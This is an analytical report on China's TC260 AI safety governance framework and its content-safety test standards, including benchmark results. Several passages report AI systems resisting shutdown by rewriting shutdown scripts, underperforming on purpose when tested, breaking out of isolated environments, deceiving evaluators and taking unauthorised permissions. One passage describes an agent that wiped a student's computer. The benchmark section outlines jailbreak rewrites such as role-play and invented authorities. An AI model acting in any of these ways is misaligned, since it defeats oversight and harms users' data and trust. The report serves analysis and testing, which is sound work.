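Since version 1.0, the framework has listed supply chain disruption among technical defects, where it doesn't fit well. TC260 uses the term to describe certain countries using technology monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. The cause is a foreign government's decision, and the chips may work perfectly. A company outside China would probably treat this as a business risk.

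Over two years, TC260 went from treating uncontrollable AI as a future risk to treating a more concrete version of the problem as a flaw in present models. Version 1.0 listed it last of all the risks, under ethics, where TC260 imagined AI that replicated itself, became self-aware and tried to seize control from humans. In version 3.0, the entry on behaviour that departs from expectations describes models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do or refuse a user's instructions.

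A box beside the entry gives cases from industry reports. Some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script to continue a task. Others deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, and others broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 does not name the models or companies or give rates, so the box shows that these behaviours have occurred but not how common they are.

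### Application risks: agents, robots and cyberattacks

In 2024, TC260 sorted application risks by where the harm lands: in cyberspace, in the real world, in people's thinking or in ethics. The 13 entries included leaks by careless employees, help with crimes, deepfakes that fool face recognition, and "information cocoons", in which personalised services show people only what they already like. Agents had no heading. In version 3.0 they come first, with four risks that the booking agent can illustrate:

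- **Identity and permissions.** An engineer gives the agent a clerk's account, which lets it cancel any patient's appointment.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The patient asks for the earliest slot, and the agent books one in a city 300 kilometres away.
- **Tool calls.** An attacker tampers with the calendar plugin, which then returns slots that do not exist.
- **Memory.** The agent remembers that the patient once booked for her diabetic father, and records her as diabetic.

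Ren Kui of Zhejiang University used nearly the same four headings at a Chinese computing conference in October 2026, according to *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026). He spoke a month after version 3.0 came out, so the similarity may well reflect its influence rather than an independent finding.

Embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act physically, comes next and also has four risks. The machine may misperceive its surroundings because of a spoofed signal or a sudden change in light. It may injure someone or break something. People may become emotionally dependent on a machine designed to seem human, or be unable to establish who is responsible when it hurts them. The last risk concerns groups of machines. For example, a flaw in a shared protocol could stop forty hospital delivery robots at once and cut a ward off from its medicines.

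TC260 next covers AI's effect on cybersecurity. Attackers can now give orders in ordinary language and need much less skill, while defences that depend on fixed rules and known samples fall behind. A further entry covers agents that attack on their own initiative. An agent may break into a system to complete a legitimate task.

This entry does not fit the definition of its class well. Application risks are defined as coming from misuse, but no one has misused an agent that starts hacking during a legitimate task, or a robot whose camera fails in bright light. The heading works better if "application" means only that the system is in use, but then the class would include almost any inherent flaw once a customer encounters it.

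### Derivative risks: when nothing has gone wrong

Derivative risks can arise even if every AI system works properly and nobody misuses it. Suppose an AI booking agent lets one hospital manage with three fewer clerks, which is an ordinary management decision. If 10,000 hospitals do the same, 30,000 people need other work, even though there is no technical fault to fix.

In version 1.0, TC260 referred vaguely to changing views on employment, fertility and education. It was more direct in version 2.0, which introduced the derivative class. Sheehan and Singer quote that version's statement that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished", with a large fall in demand for traditional labour. Version 2.0 also covered the loss of people's capacity to learn and create independently, emotional dependence on humanlike systems, and ethical problems in biology and genetics as biological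 information becomes easier to obtain. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, adds pressure on energy and other resources in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

The framework puts escape from human control in the same class as slow changes such as falling demand for clerks, presumably because both cause harm well beyond the people using the system. The fall in demand may take a decade and leave time for retraining, whereas an agent that copies itself to outside servers might leave only hours to respond. The framework now lists the first steps towards losing control, such as resisting shutdown, under inherent model risks, so a company looking for everything on loss of control has to read both classes.

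The name of this class is also used inconsistently. The English contents page of version 3.0 translates the same Chinese word, 衍生, as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next. Hu Xia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the word differently. According to 李, Hu divides agent risks into inherent ones, such as hallucination, and derivative ones, meaning the use of agents for attacks and their misuse in high-risk fields. TC260 would call the second group application risks.

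### What each version changed

For the inherent class, the last row of this table compares version 3.0 with version 1.0.

| Version | Added | Moved or merged | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Inherent and application classes, with 13 risks each | – | – |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | Derivative class; fuller treatment of jobs, energy and open-source models; risk grading; principles for trustworthy AI | Broad social effects go to the derivative class; safety guidelines follow the life cycle | Separate guidelines for developers, service providers and two groups of users |
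| 3.0 (September 2026) | Headings for agents and embodied AI; an appendix on agents; inherent risks such as flawed synthetic data and unexpected behaviour | Models and algorithms separate; adversarial attacks join injection attacks; data leaks join improper data handling | No inherent risk disappears outright |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three risk classes to version 1.0, but the 2024 text has only two. Adding the third was the main structural change of 2025. Jiang's China Daily article, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), gives more emphasis to the shift from a static list of risks to a method covering the whole life cycle.

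Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It warns that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Version 1.0 had already mentioned that flaws in a foundation model can pass to the products built on it, but not that criminals could misuse a downloaded copy.

The other change expanded the warning about weapons. In 2024, TC260 wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 text added that extremist groups might acquire the relevant knowledge through a model that retrieves documents from outside sources. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

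### Pairing each risk with a countermeasure

The central idea of all three versions is that every risk should lead to an action a developer or operator can take. In version 3.0, each class of risk has a matching set of technical countermeasures. Another chapter covers governance measures carried out by regulators, industry bodies and others, including regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision.

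TC260 ended version 1.0 with a table that gives each risk the number of its countermeasure. The table pairs poor labelling with a clause on using truthful, precise and diverse data and filtering out errors. It pairs information cocoons with a clause that calls for strict measures against the abuse of systems that build profiles of users from their questions. Both pairs make sense, and a company could assign either countermeasure to a named employee.

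Other risks and clauses match much less closely. One clause, on secure development standards, is paired with five of the six risks from models and algorithms, from bias to theft. The use of AI for cyberattacks is paired with a clause on protecting the model from interference while it runs, which does little about the risk because a model can write a phishing email without any interference. A few pairs look like mistakes. The heading for dangerous errors in finance, traffic and medical diagnosis is paired only with a clause on tracing the end use of AI to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction, which does not address such errors.

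The framework's countermeasures are weakest for the broadest social risks. For challenges to the traditional social order, TC260 prescribed emergency controls in key sectors and checks against discrimination, neither of which would help a worker who has lost her job, such as a booking clerk.

Some remedies in version 2.0 were more specific. Sheehan and Singer mention circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations in which people might lose control of a system. They found the remedy for open-source flaws unsatisfying because it only calls for stronger assessment of how the flaws spread. They also cite the instruction to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets, which was in version 1.0 in almost the same words. That instruction is hard to carry out fully if, as they say, models inevitably absorb such knowledge during training.

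### Grading a hospital booking agent

TC260 added risk grading in 2025 because a list of risks alone has the same entries for a village clinic and a national payment system. Appendix 1 of version 3.0 contains the current grading principles. TC260 grades a risk by the setting in which people use the system, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. The grade determines how strong the countermeasures should be. Version 2.0 had five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

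The booking agent is used in health care, which raises its risk grade. Booking is still an administrative job, and most errors waste a patient's afternoon, although a missed cancer check could do far more harm. In version 1.0, TC260 already told users in sectors that affect people's health to assess and grade their own risks, and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. For a hospital, that could mean keeping a staffed telephone line.

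Intelligence depends on what the agent decides for itself. One version shows the patient three free slots and waits for her to choose, so it can make a poor suggestion. A more capable version reads her description of her symptoms, judges how urgent they are, picks the department and moves other patients to make room. If it misjudges the symptoms, it can give someone having a heart attack a dermatology appointment for the following week.

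If one booking in 200 went wrong, a hospital with 400 bookings a day would have two errors, which a clerk could quickly correct. A regional platform with 200,000 bookings a day would have 1,000, too many to check by hand.

On these three factors, the simple agent in one hospital could reasonably receive a grade of moderate. The capable agent on the regional platform should receive considerable, or major if it can rearrange urgent appointments without a human check. Two careful reviewers might still disagree by a level. Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 grading system as relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and note that its drafters wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it. For instance, a health regulator would have to decide whether small scale can ever offset the risk of a dangerous setting.

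Another Chinese scheme with five levels for agents is easy to confuse with this one. In June 2026, the website of the state news agency Xinhua published a guide to assistant agents, with CAICT as a partner. 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) explains that the guide's levels measure how well an agent is protected, from basic compliance at L1 to defence against persistent, sophisticated attackers at L5. Level five therefore means the strongest protection in the Xinhua guide but the highest risk under TC260. The two schemes can work together. For example, a hospital that has graded its risk as major would then look for an agent with a high L number.

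### Managing an agent once it is running

Appendix 2 of version 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents. It fills nine pages in Chinese, compared with three for the grading principles and two for Appendix 3, on trustworthy AI. In the preface, TC260 explains this attention by saying that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The framework's principles also list loss of control over agents as a prominent risk.

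The four agent risks concern an agent's identity and permissions, its plans, its tools and its memory. The Xinhua guide covers similar topics step by step, from the input an agent receives to its cooperation with other agents. According to 新华网, the guide requires separate storage for each session's memory, a gateway that limits which tools the agent can call, an isolated environment for its actions, and human review of dangerous ones. In health care, an agent's advice on diagnosis or treatment may not replace that of a licensed doctor, and patients' private data must be strictly isolated. The booking agent could send a patient with a mole to a skin clinic, but a doctor would have to decide whether the mole is harmless.

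Much of the Chinese debate concerns why instructions alone are not enough. 李 reports that Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, considers agents clever but naive and very easily misled. Because they work in natural language, which is ambiguous, it is hard to state exactly where their authority ends. In 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying of CAICT says that a prompt instruction forbidding internet access does not replace disconnecting the network. Hu also calls for a new assessment whenever an agent gains a tool or a permission, so the hospital would have to test its booking agent again if it added prescription reminders.

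Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, argues that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the people, organisations and platforms behind it must. Yu proposes digital identities that let investigators trace each agent. 李 records four prohibitions proposed by another speaker at the same conference: an agent may not set its own ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, expand its own resources or widen its own permissions. The last two would be fairly easy to enforce with ordinary access controls. The first is much harder to enforce because an agent that plans for itself constantly sets smaller goals, and one of these can replace the original goal without any visible moment of change.

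### Guidance today, a mandatory standard to come

Companies have no legal duty to follow any version of the framework. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that version 3.0 is a benchmark that regulators can use to judge a company's conduct. Users may also place more trust in companies that follow it. The interview appears in English in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) and at greater length in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The interviewer pointed out that the text also forbids certain conduct when downloading and using open-source models. Companies whose regulators consult the framework may therefore feel more pressure to follow it than a foreign reader would infer from "not mandatory".

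The guidance has also turned into standards quickly. Four months after version 1.0, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 issued a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on classifying and grading risks. In January 2026 it published a draft guide to safe AI applications.

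Rules for agents are developing faster. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy on them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first time China has systematically governed agents as a separate subject instead of one more application of language models. According to commentary in The Wire, an Indian news site, the policy calls for tiered governance and a system of standards covering interoperability, quality evaluation and certification. In July 2026 China began work on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Companies are legally bound by a mandatory standard once it takes effect, so protecting the booking agent would no longer be voluntary for the hospital's supplier.

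Outside readers disagree more about the framework's purpose than its content. Sheehan and Singer judge that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic use, although versions 1.0 and 2.0 both came with an official English translation, which suggests a foreign audience. They point out that version 1.0 had led to Chinese standards, and that version 2.0 came out at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting that would have suited a diplomatic text better. They also doubt that the nearly 30 risks in version 2.0 matter equally. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect that to continue. Geopolitechs reads the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI while it is in no hurry to make new binding law.

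Chinese commentary on version 3.0 has been favourable, which is unsurprising because two of the three experts in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) work for organisations that helped to draft the text. One of them, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, nevertheless said that China lacks regular professional testing for polluted training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. This is a serious admission, because countermeasures are of little use if nobody can test whether they work, and TC260 itself lists the first two problems as inherent risks.

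Wen responded to the worry that safety rules hold back innovation by arguing that their strictness should match the risk found. That is sensible as long as someone can measure the risk, which requires the tests that Wang said were missing.

### Three classes or four layers?

The three classes overlap with the four layers. As the table of inherent risks shows, the inherent class contains most of the training data, model and system layers under its own headings. TC260 has in effect grouped those layers into one class, then added a class for use and another for society. The class for society is the clearest gain, because it can include job losses, which don't fit in any of the four layers.

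The boundary between inherent and application risks is much less satisfactory, and agents have made it worse. TC260 lists flaws in the plugins that agents call as running environment risks, which are inherent, but lists plugins that an attacker has hijacked or poisoned as agent risks, which are application risks. A poisoned agent memory is likewise both a data risk and an agent risk. If someone tampers with the hospital's calendar plugin, two reviewers could file the incident in different classes and both cite the text. On the four-layer map, it would go under plugins, in the system platform, and the engineer who maintains the plugin would be contacted.

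Duplicate entries are useful because a company that builds agents may read only the agent section, and it needs to find poisoned memory there. Repetition does little harm in a checklist, but a regulator who counts incidents to learn whether inherent failures are becoming more common needs each case recorded under only one category.

Some incidents are hard to classify under either scheme. 李 reports that Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described one at the October conference. A student told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside an isolated sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data. Under version 3.0, this could be unexpected behaviour by the model, a planning error by the agent or an abuse of permissions. Under the four-layer scheme, it could belong to the model layer, because the model ignored its instructions, or to the system layer,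 because the system let the model reach the computer.

In 新华每日电讯, Hu Naying argues that such overstepping comes from the model, the task and the environment together. If training rewards finishing a task with little regard for how it is done, a capable model will try to get around obstacles, and a badly configured environment will let it. On this account, the student's loss had at least two causes, and fixing either might have prevented it. Recording both causes would be better than debating which class the incident belongs to.

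## China's tests for illegal and harmful content

Testing a chatbot for "content that threatens public safety or ethics" requires first deciding which answers count, which questions to ask and how many bad answers are too many. Chinese authorities have set out these decisions in 2019 rules on online content, a 2024 technical document on generative AI and a 2025 national standard. Under these documents, a company that offers a chatbot to the public needs at least 2,000 test questions, and 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

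### Eleven illegal kinds and nine harmful kinds

The categories come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), which took effect in March 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Nobody may produce, copy or publish information in the illegal categories. Publishers must "prevent and resist" information in the harmful categories, and platforms must keep it off home pages, trending lists and other prominent places.

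| Illegal information | Harmful information |
|---|---|
| Opposition to the basic principles of the constitution | Exaggerated headlines that do not match the content |
| Threats to national security, leaks of state secrets, subversion, damage to national unity | Hype about gossip and scandals |
| Harm to the honour or interests of the state | Improper comments on disasters and major accidents |
| Distortion or denial of the deeds of heroes and martyrs | Sexual innuendo |
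| Promotion of terrorism or extremism | Gore, horror and cruelty that cause distress |
| Incitement of ethnic hatred or discrimination | Incitement of discrimination against groups or regions |
| Attacks on state religious policy, promotion of cults and superstition | Vulgar or tasteless content |
| Rumours that disturb economic or social order | Content that may lead minors to copy unsafe acts or form bad habits |
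| Pornography, gambling, violence, incitement to crime | Anything else that is bad for the online environment |
| Insults, defamation, violations of privacy and other rights | – |
| Anything else that laws or regulations prohibit | – |

The word for "harmful" in the Chinese text, *网络信息内容生态治理规定*, is 不良. Other translators use "adverse" or "unhealthy", which describe celebrity gossip more accurately than "harmful" does.

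Both lists end with a catch-all, so officials can extend them without amending the rules. Several other entries are also hard to test for. A tester can ask a chatbot how to make a bomb and check the reply, but an "improper" comment on a flood is harder to define. It could mean mocking the victims or asking why the dam failed.

### From 20 kinds of information to 31 risks

In February 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) adapted these categories to AI. The document supports China's 2023 rules on generative AI services. Operators assess their own service against it or hire an outside assessor, and submit the results when they file the service with the authorities. TC260 defines illegal and harmful information by the 20 kinds above, but its tests use a new list of 31 risks in five groups.

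| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 | No minimum |
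| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 | No minimum |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical information | 20 | No minimum |

The 31 risks overlap only partly with the 2019 lists. They omit exaggerated headlines and include trade secrets and unfair competition, which were not on the 2019 lists. Accuracy counts only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and automatic control. The operator of the homework chatbot would probably not have to count a wrong year for a battle as a failure.

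The minimums also show which risks TC260 wants operators to test most thoroughly. Operators need at least 50 questions and 200 keywords for harm to the national image. For danger to someone's physical or mental health, which would cover a chatbot that encourages a student to starve herself, they need only 20 questions and no keywords.

### What changed in the national standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260 managed the drafting, and Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek took part, so some developers helped to write the tests for their own models. The standard keeps the 31 risks from the 2024 document almost word for word. The list was a binding part of that document, but it is now in an appendix "for reference",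 as are the question banks and most of the sampling methods.

The 5% limit on bad content in a data source and the 90% pass rate for the model's answers remain in the main text. Operators still can't ignore the list of risks, because an answer passes only if it contains none of them. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, but operators have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the filing process. In a preface to its English translation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

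The 2025 standard omits several clauses that TC260 published in 2024. In one, TC260 told operators to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The standard has no test for these dangers either, although TC260 covers similar ones in its broader risk framework. The standard also drops the duty to build only on foundation models that have been through filing, the ban on training with information blocked under Chinese law, and the assessment of chip supplies.

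Under the 2024 text, operators had to act against any user who entered illegal or harmful information three times in a row or five times in a day. Operators now set and announce their own limits. New clauses require updates for models that run on phones and other devices, and checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

### One list for training data and answers

Operators check training data for 29 of the 31 risks, leaving out the two that concern specific services, and check the model's answers for all 31. They must also screen users' input for illegal and harmful information. The same list therefore applies to both the training data layer and the application layer.

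A single list saves work because an operator can use the same definitions and much of the same software throughout. But text that is unacceptable as an answer can be useful as training material. For example, a model that has never seen an ethnic insult may not recognise one in a student's message. Operators can teach the model to respond safely by including such examples in safety data, which they should store apart from other training data.

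The checks on training data come in four steps:

1. Before collecting from a website, supplier or open dataset, the operator examines a random sample. If more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, the operator must not use that source.
2. After collection, the operator samples each source again and applies the same limit.
3. The operator filters all the data with keywords, classifiers, human checks or other methods.
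4. Reviewers read at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and must find at least 96% acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data and must find at least 98% acceptable.

The lower requirement for human reviewers probably allows for problems that software misses.

The first step is the weak point because the standard sets no sample size for it. Suppose one post in ten on a student forum is unacceptable, twice the limit. An operator who reads 20 posts has a 39% chance of finding no more than one unacceptable post and therefore accepting the forum. With 200 posts, the chance of accepting it falls to about 1%.

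Passing the last step doesn't make the data clean either. A dataset of a billion items that is 98% acceptable contains 20 million unacceptable ones. The two thresholds keep developers from neglecting their data, but the model will still learn from some of the material on the list.

### Testing the answers and the refusals

For the main test of the model, the operator builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank must cover all 31 risks and every language and type of output the service offers. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so the operator has wide discretion over the other 870, and over how hard the questions are.

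Reviewers put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and judge the answers. A second check, also with at least 1,000 questions, uses keywords and classifiers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each check. The 2024 document had three checks, with separate ones for keywords and classifiers.

The 10% failure rate applies to the model's original output, before any filter has changed or blocked it, and the test questions are designed to elicit bad answers. Most students ask about ordinary schoolwork, such as fractions. In a product that teenagers use, the failure rate among the answers they see should therefore be much lower than 10%, though the test doesn't measure it.

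A model could do well on this test by refusing every question, so the tester also uses two other question banks, each with at least 500 questions. One contains questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second.

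A specialised service can leave out questions on subjects it doesn't cover. If the homework chatbot teaches only mathematics, its operator may drop the history questions from the second bank, but must then add history questions to those the model should refuse.

### The arithmetic of a 90% pass rate

Even if every answer is judged correctly, the result depends partly on which questions are sampled. If a model answers a share p of all possible questions acceptably, the number of acceptable answers in a random sample of n questions averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For a model with a true rate of 89% and a sample of 1,000, the average is 890 and the standard deviation is 9.9. The pass mark of 900 is about one standard deviation above the average, so this model passes about one time in six, although its true rate is below 90%.

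| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing two separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

The second check makes a lucky pass much less likely if the operator draws a fresh sample for it. It also makes a model exactly at the required 90% fail most of the time. But the standard doesn't limit the number of attempts. If an operator's model is at 89% and the operator runs both checks ten times, with new samples each time, it has about a 25% chance of passing at least once.

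These figures assume a very large pool of questions. If the bank has only the minimum 2,000 and the model answers 89% of them acceptably, a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank, and the chance of passing one check falls from 17% to about 9%. A regulator could limit the chance of passing a model that answers 90% or less acceptably to 5% by keeping the sample of 1,000 and raising the pass mark to 916.

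Errors in judging a model's answers can affect its score more than luck does. In September 2026 a public testing centre in Shanghai launched an automated service that checks models for illegal content, bias and factual errors. 上海经信委 (2026) reports in *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* that the service is at least 95% accurate in judging unacceptable answers. If software with 95% accuracy makes mistakes equally often on good and bad answers, about 94% of a model's answers must be acceptable for it to reach the 90% pass mark. If all the mistakes are bad answers that the software misses, a model can pass with only 85% acceptable answers. An operator can't tell which case applies from the accuracy figure alone.

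A bigger problem is that this kind of test is likely to miss rare failures. A fault that occurs in one answer in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 questions, but a service that gives a million answers a day would produce it about 100 times daily. Even if all 1,000 answers were acceptable, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.3%.

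Failures can also be concentrated in one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum 50 on terrorism, a sample of 1,000 contains about 25 of them. A model that answers all 25 dangerously and the rest well still passes, with a score of 97.5%. It would usually pass the refusal test too, because only about 12 of that test's 300 questions would concern terrorism, and a model is allowed to answer 15 that it should refuse. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk but no minimum score, and an answer containing a regional insult counts as much as one giving instructions for an attack. A separate pass mark for the most dangerous risks would fix this with little extra work.

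### M3-SafetyBench: content safety and functional safety

*M3-SafetyBench*, a benchmark of Chinese-language models by 杨, 程 and colleagues, shows how much results depend on the questions. It cites both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard, but its test is much larger. It divides safety into content safety, which concerns what a model writes, and functional safety, which concerns weaknesses in the model's data handling, code, hardware and software.

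The content part covers 30 subjects, 20 of them general and 10 from education, including school bullying and psychological counselling. Half use multiple-choice questions with 20 options, so a random guess is right 5% of the time. The other half use open questions. A model trained for the purpose judges the answers to these as safe, unsafe or disputed, and disputed answers count as safe.

To simulate attackers, the researchers rewrote many of the open questions in four ways. Some versions asked the model to play a role, some demanded a particular style, some put meaningless text before the question or dictated how the answer should begin, and some cited invented authorities. Another 6,251 prompts test whether the model refuses when it should. The researchers report a total of more than 170,000 items, but the counts in their tables add up to about 191,000.

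They tested 19 models, of which 14 were open models with no more than 20 billion parameters and five were closed. All are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are more useful for comparing types of question than for choosing a model. This selection gives scores out of 100:

| Model | Open questions | Rewritten attacks | Refusals | Political safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
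| Doubao-pro-32k (closed) | 97.75 | 94.84 | 92.92 | 97.09 | 96.76 |
| qwen-plus-0112 (closed) | 99.17 | 95.97 | 98.52 | 96.85 | 96.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.45 | 93.83 | 97.26 | 96.44 | 95.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.43 | 84.04 | 91.70 | 92.93 | 92.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.32 | 86.35 | 90.72 | 90.37 | 88.09 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 84.64 | 79.09 | 80.34 | 86.58 | 86.39 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 84.87 | 79.87 | 88.61 | 69.05 | 69.63 |

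Ten of the 19 models scored at least 90 on the open questions, but only six did so on the rewritten attacks. An operator who writes a question bank with only plain questions could therefore pass a model that would fail on disguised ones. Two models, qwen-plus and Qwen2.5-14B, refused at least 95% of the prompts they should have refused. The other 17 might still pass the national standard's refusal test, which uses different questions, but these results suggest that 95% was hard for models of this generation to reach.

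Within the Qwen2.5 family, the overall score rose with model size, from 69.63 for the smallest model to 95.94 for the largest. Much of the smallest model's low score came from a lack of knowledge. It scored only 47.21 on the multiple-choice questions, and 杨 and colleagues count a wrong fact about medicine or law as a safety failure.

Unlike the national standard, M3-SafetyBench has no set of questions that a model must not refuse. Its scoring rule also marks a multiple-choice reply as correct if it names no option, so a model that declined every question would probably score close to 100 throughout. 杨 and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of replies named no option or more than one, so the rule barely affected these results. A developer who trained a model to do well on the benchmark could still exploit the rule.

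For functional safety, the researchers tested a smaller group of models and had people review the results. Each flaw gets one score for reach, which is how much of the system, its users and its data it affects, and another from experts for the damage it could do. The two scores are averaged, so a flaw with a reach of 3 and damage of 6 gets 4.5, which falls in the middle of three risk levels. The researchers ran models with Ollama and a web interface called OpenWebUI, and found unencrypted connections and failed integrity checks. CAICT later linked Ollama to exposed servers.

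The highest published risk score was 4.8 out of 10, for data security in two Qwen2 models. One has 14 times as many parameters as the other, so their identical scores fit the researchers' conclusion that most of the flaws were in the operating system and supporting software. Replacing the model may not fix such flaws.

In 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security inspected AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration, and found a similar imbalance (每经网, *公安部网安局*, 2026). It found that most operators still concentrated on making models "say fewer wrong things" and could not show that they controlled how data moved and who used their systems. The bureau added that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. A company that builds on a filed model must complete its own registration and safety assessment, so the homework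 company can't rely on its supplier's paperwork.

### Protection from harm and political censorship

The 31 risks include harms that most governments would recognise, such as terrorism, discrimination and invasion of privacy, but also subversion of the socialist system and damage to the national image. Critics object that the list mixes protecting people with protecting a government from criticism. In its preface to the 2024 document, CSET similarly distinguishes risks widely recognised abroad from those specific to China's tightly censored internet.

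Critics raised this problem before the categories applied to AI. When the 2019 rules came out, the Japanese news agency Kyodo warned that officials could punish a wide range of content, depending on how the Party and government interpreted the text. Yamamoto quotes the report in *ネットワーク情報コンテンツ環境ガバナンス規定* and adds that the Party and government decide whether information is good or bad in China, while individuals in Japan judge for themselves. Two months after the rules took effect, *China's Provinces at Forefront of Online Censorship Enforcement* (Azeem, 2020) described regional news outlets, internet providers and social media platforms working together to remove "rumors".

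Other countries also make platforms remove illegal content. According to Jufang Wang's *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, the difference is that debates in liberal democracies weigh this duty against freedom of expression. The Chinese tests partly offset the pressure to censor by letting a model refuse only 5% of the questions it is supposed to answer, including questions about China's political system and history. But its answers still have to avoid harming the national image. If a student asks the homework chatbot about a painful episode in the Party's past, the chatbot can fail one test by refusing to answer and the other by answering frankly, so the operator's safest course is to train the model to give the official account.

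Chinese officials are open about the political purpose. Zhuang Rongwen (2026) defends control of online content in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article in the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhuang heads the Cyberspace Administration of China and is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. He points to rumours, cross-border fraud and the misuse of AI, and argues that a healthy internet makes more than a billion users feel safer and happier. He also repeats Xi Jinping's warning that the Party cannot stay in power for long unless it masters the internet.

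Concern about fraud and violence can justify many of the 31 risks, but it can't explain why harm to the national image is one of them, whereas the government's interest in staying in power can. Officials consider political stability part of safety, so in their view the list has a single purpose. A reader who disagrees can still accept the entries on terrorism or privacy, but will not accept a pass rate that combines them with the political entries.

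A draft revision of China's general internet regulation, *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2026), would reinforce the official view by requiring online services to uphold the Party's leadership and follow socialist core values (Article 3). The draft went out for a second public consultation in July 2026. It also has a new section on AI services. According to the summary in *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (第一财经, 2026), this section would forbid using algorithms to disrupt online opinion or evade supervision.

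M3-SafetyBench gives some evidence of how models handle political questions under these expectations. The five closed models scored between 94 and 98 for political safety. More than a third of the multiple-choice questions concern the Party and government or students' ideological and political education, and the correct answers come largely from official documents and approved textbooks. The refusal test includes 1,225 political prompts and counts refusal as the right response to all of them. High scores therefore show that the models usually gave acceptable answers or declined, but not whether the acceptable answers were complete and true.

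杨 and colleagues give political subjects a weight of 0.5 in the overall score, compared with 0.3 for personal safety and 0.2 for general safety. They also publish the three scores separately, so readers can recalculate the overall score without the political part. If the other two weights stay in proportion, the top three models keep their order, but the DeepSeek model falls from 11th place to 15th. It is the only one of the 19 models that scores higher for political safety than for personal safety.

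## Sorting risks by input, model and output: Cui et al. and IBM's AI Risk Atlas

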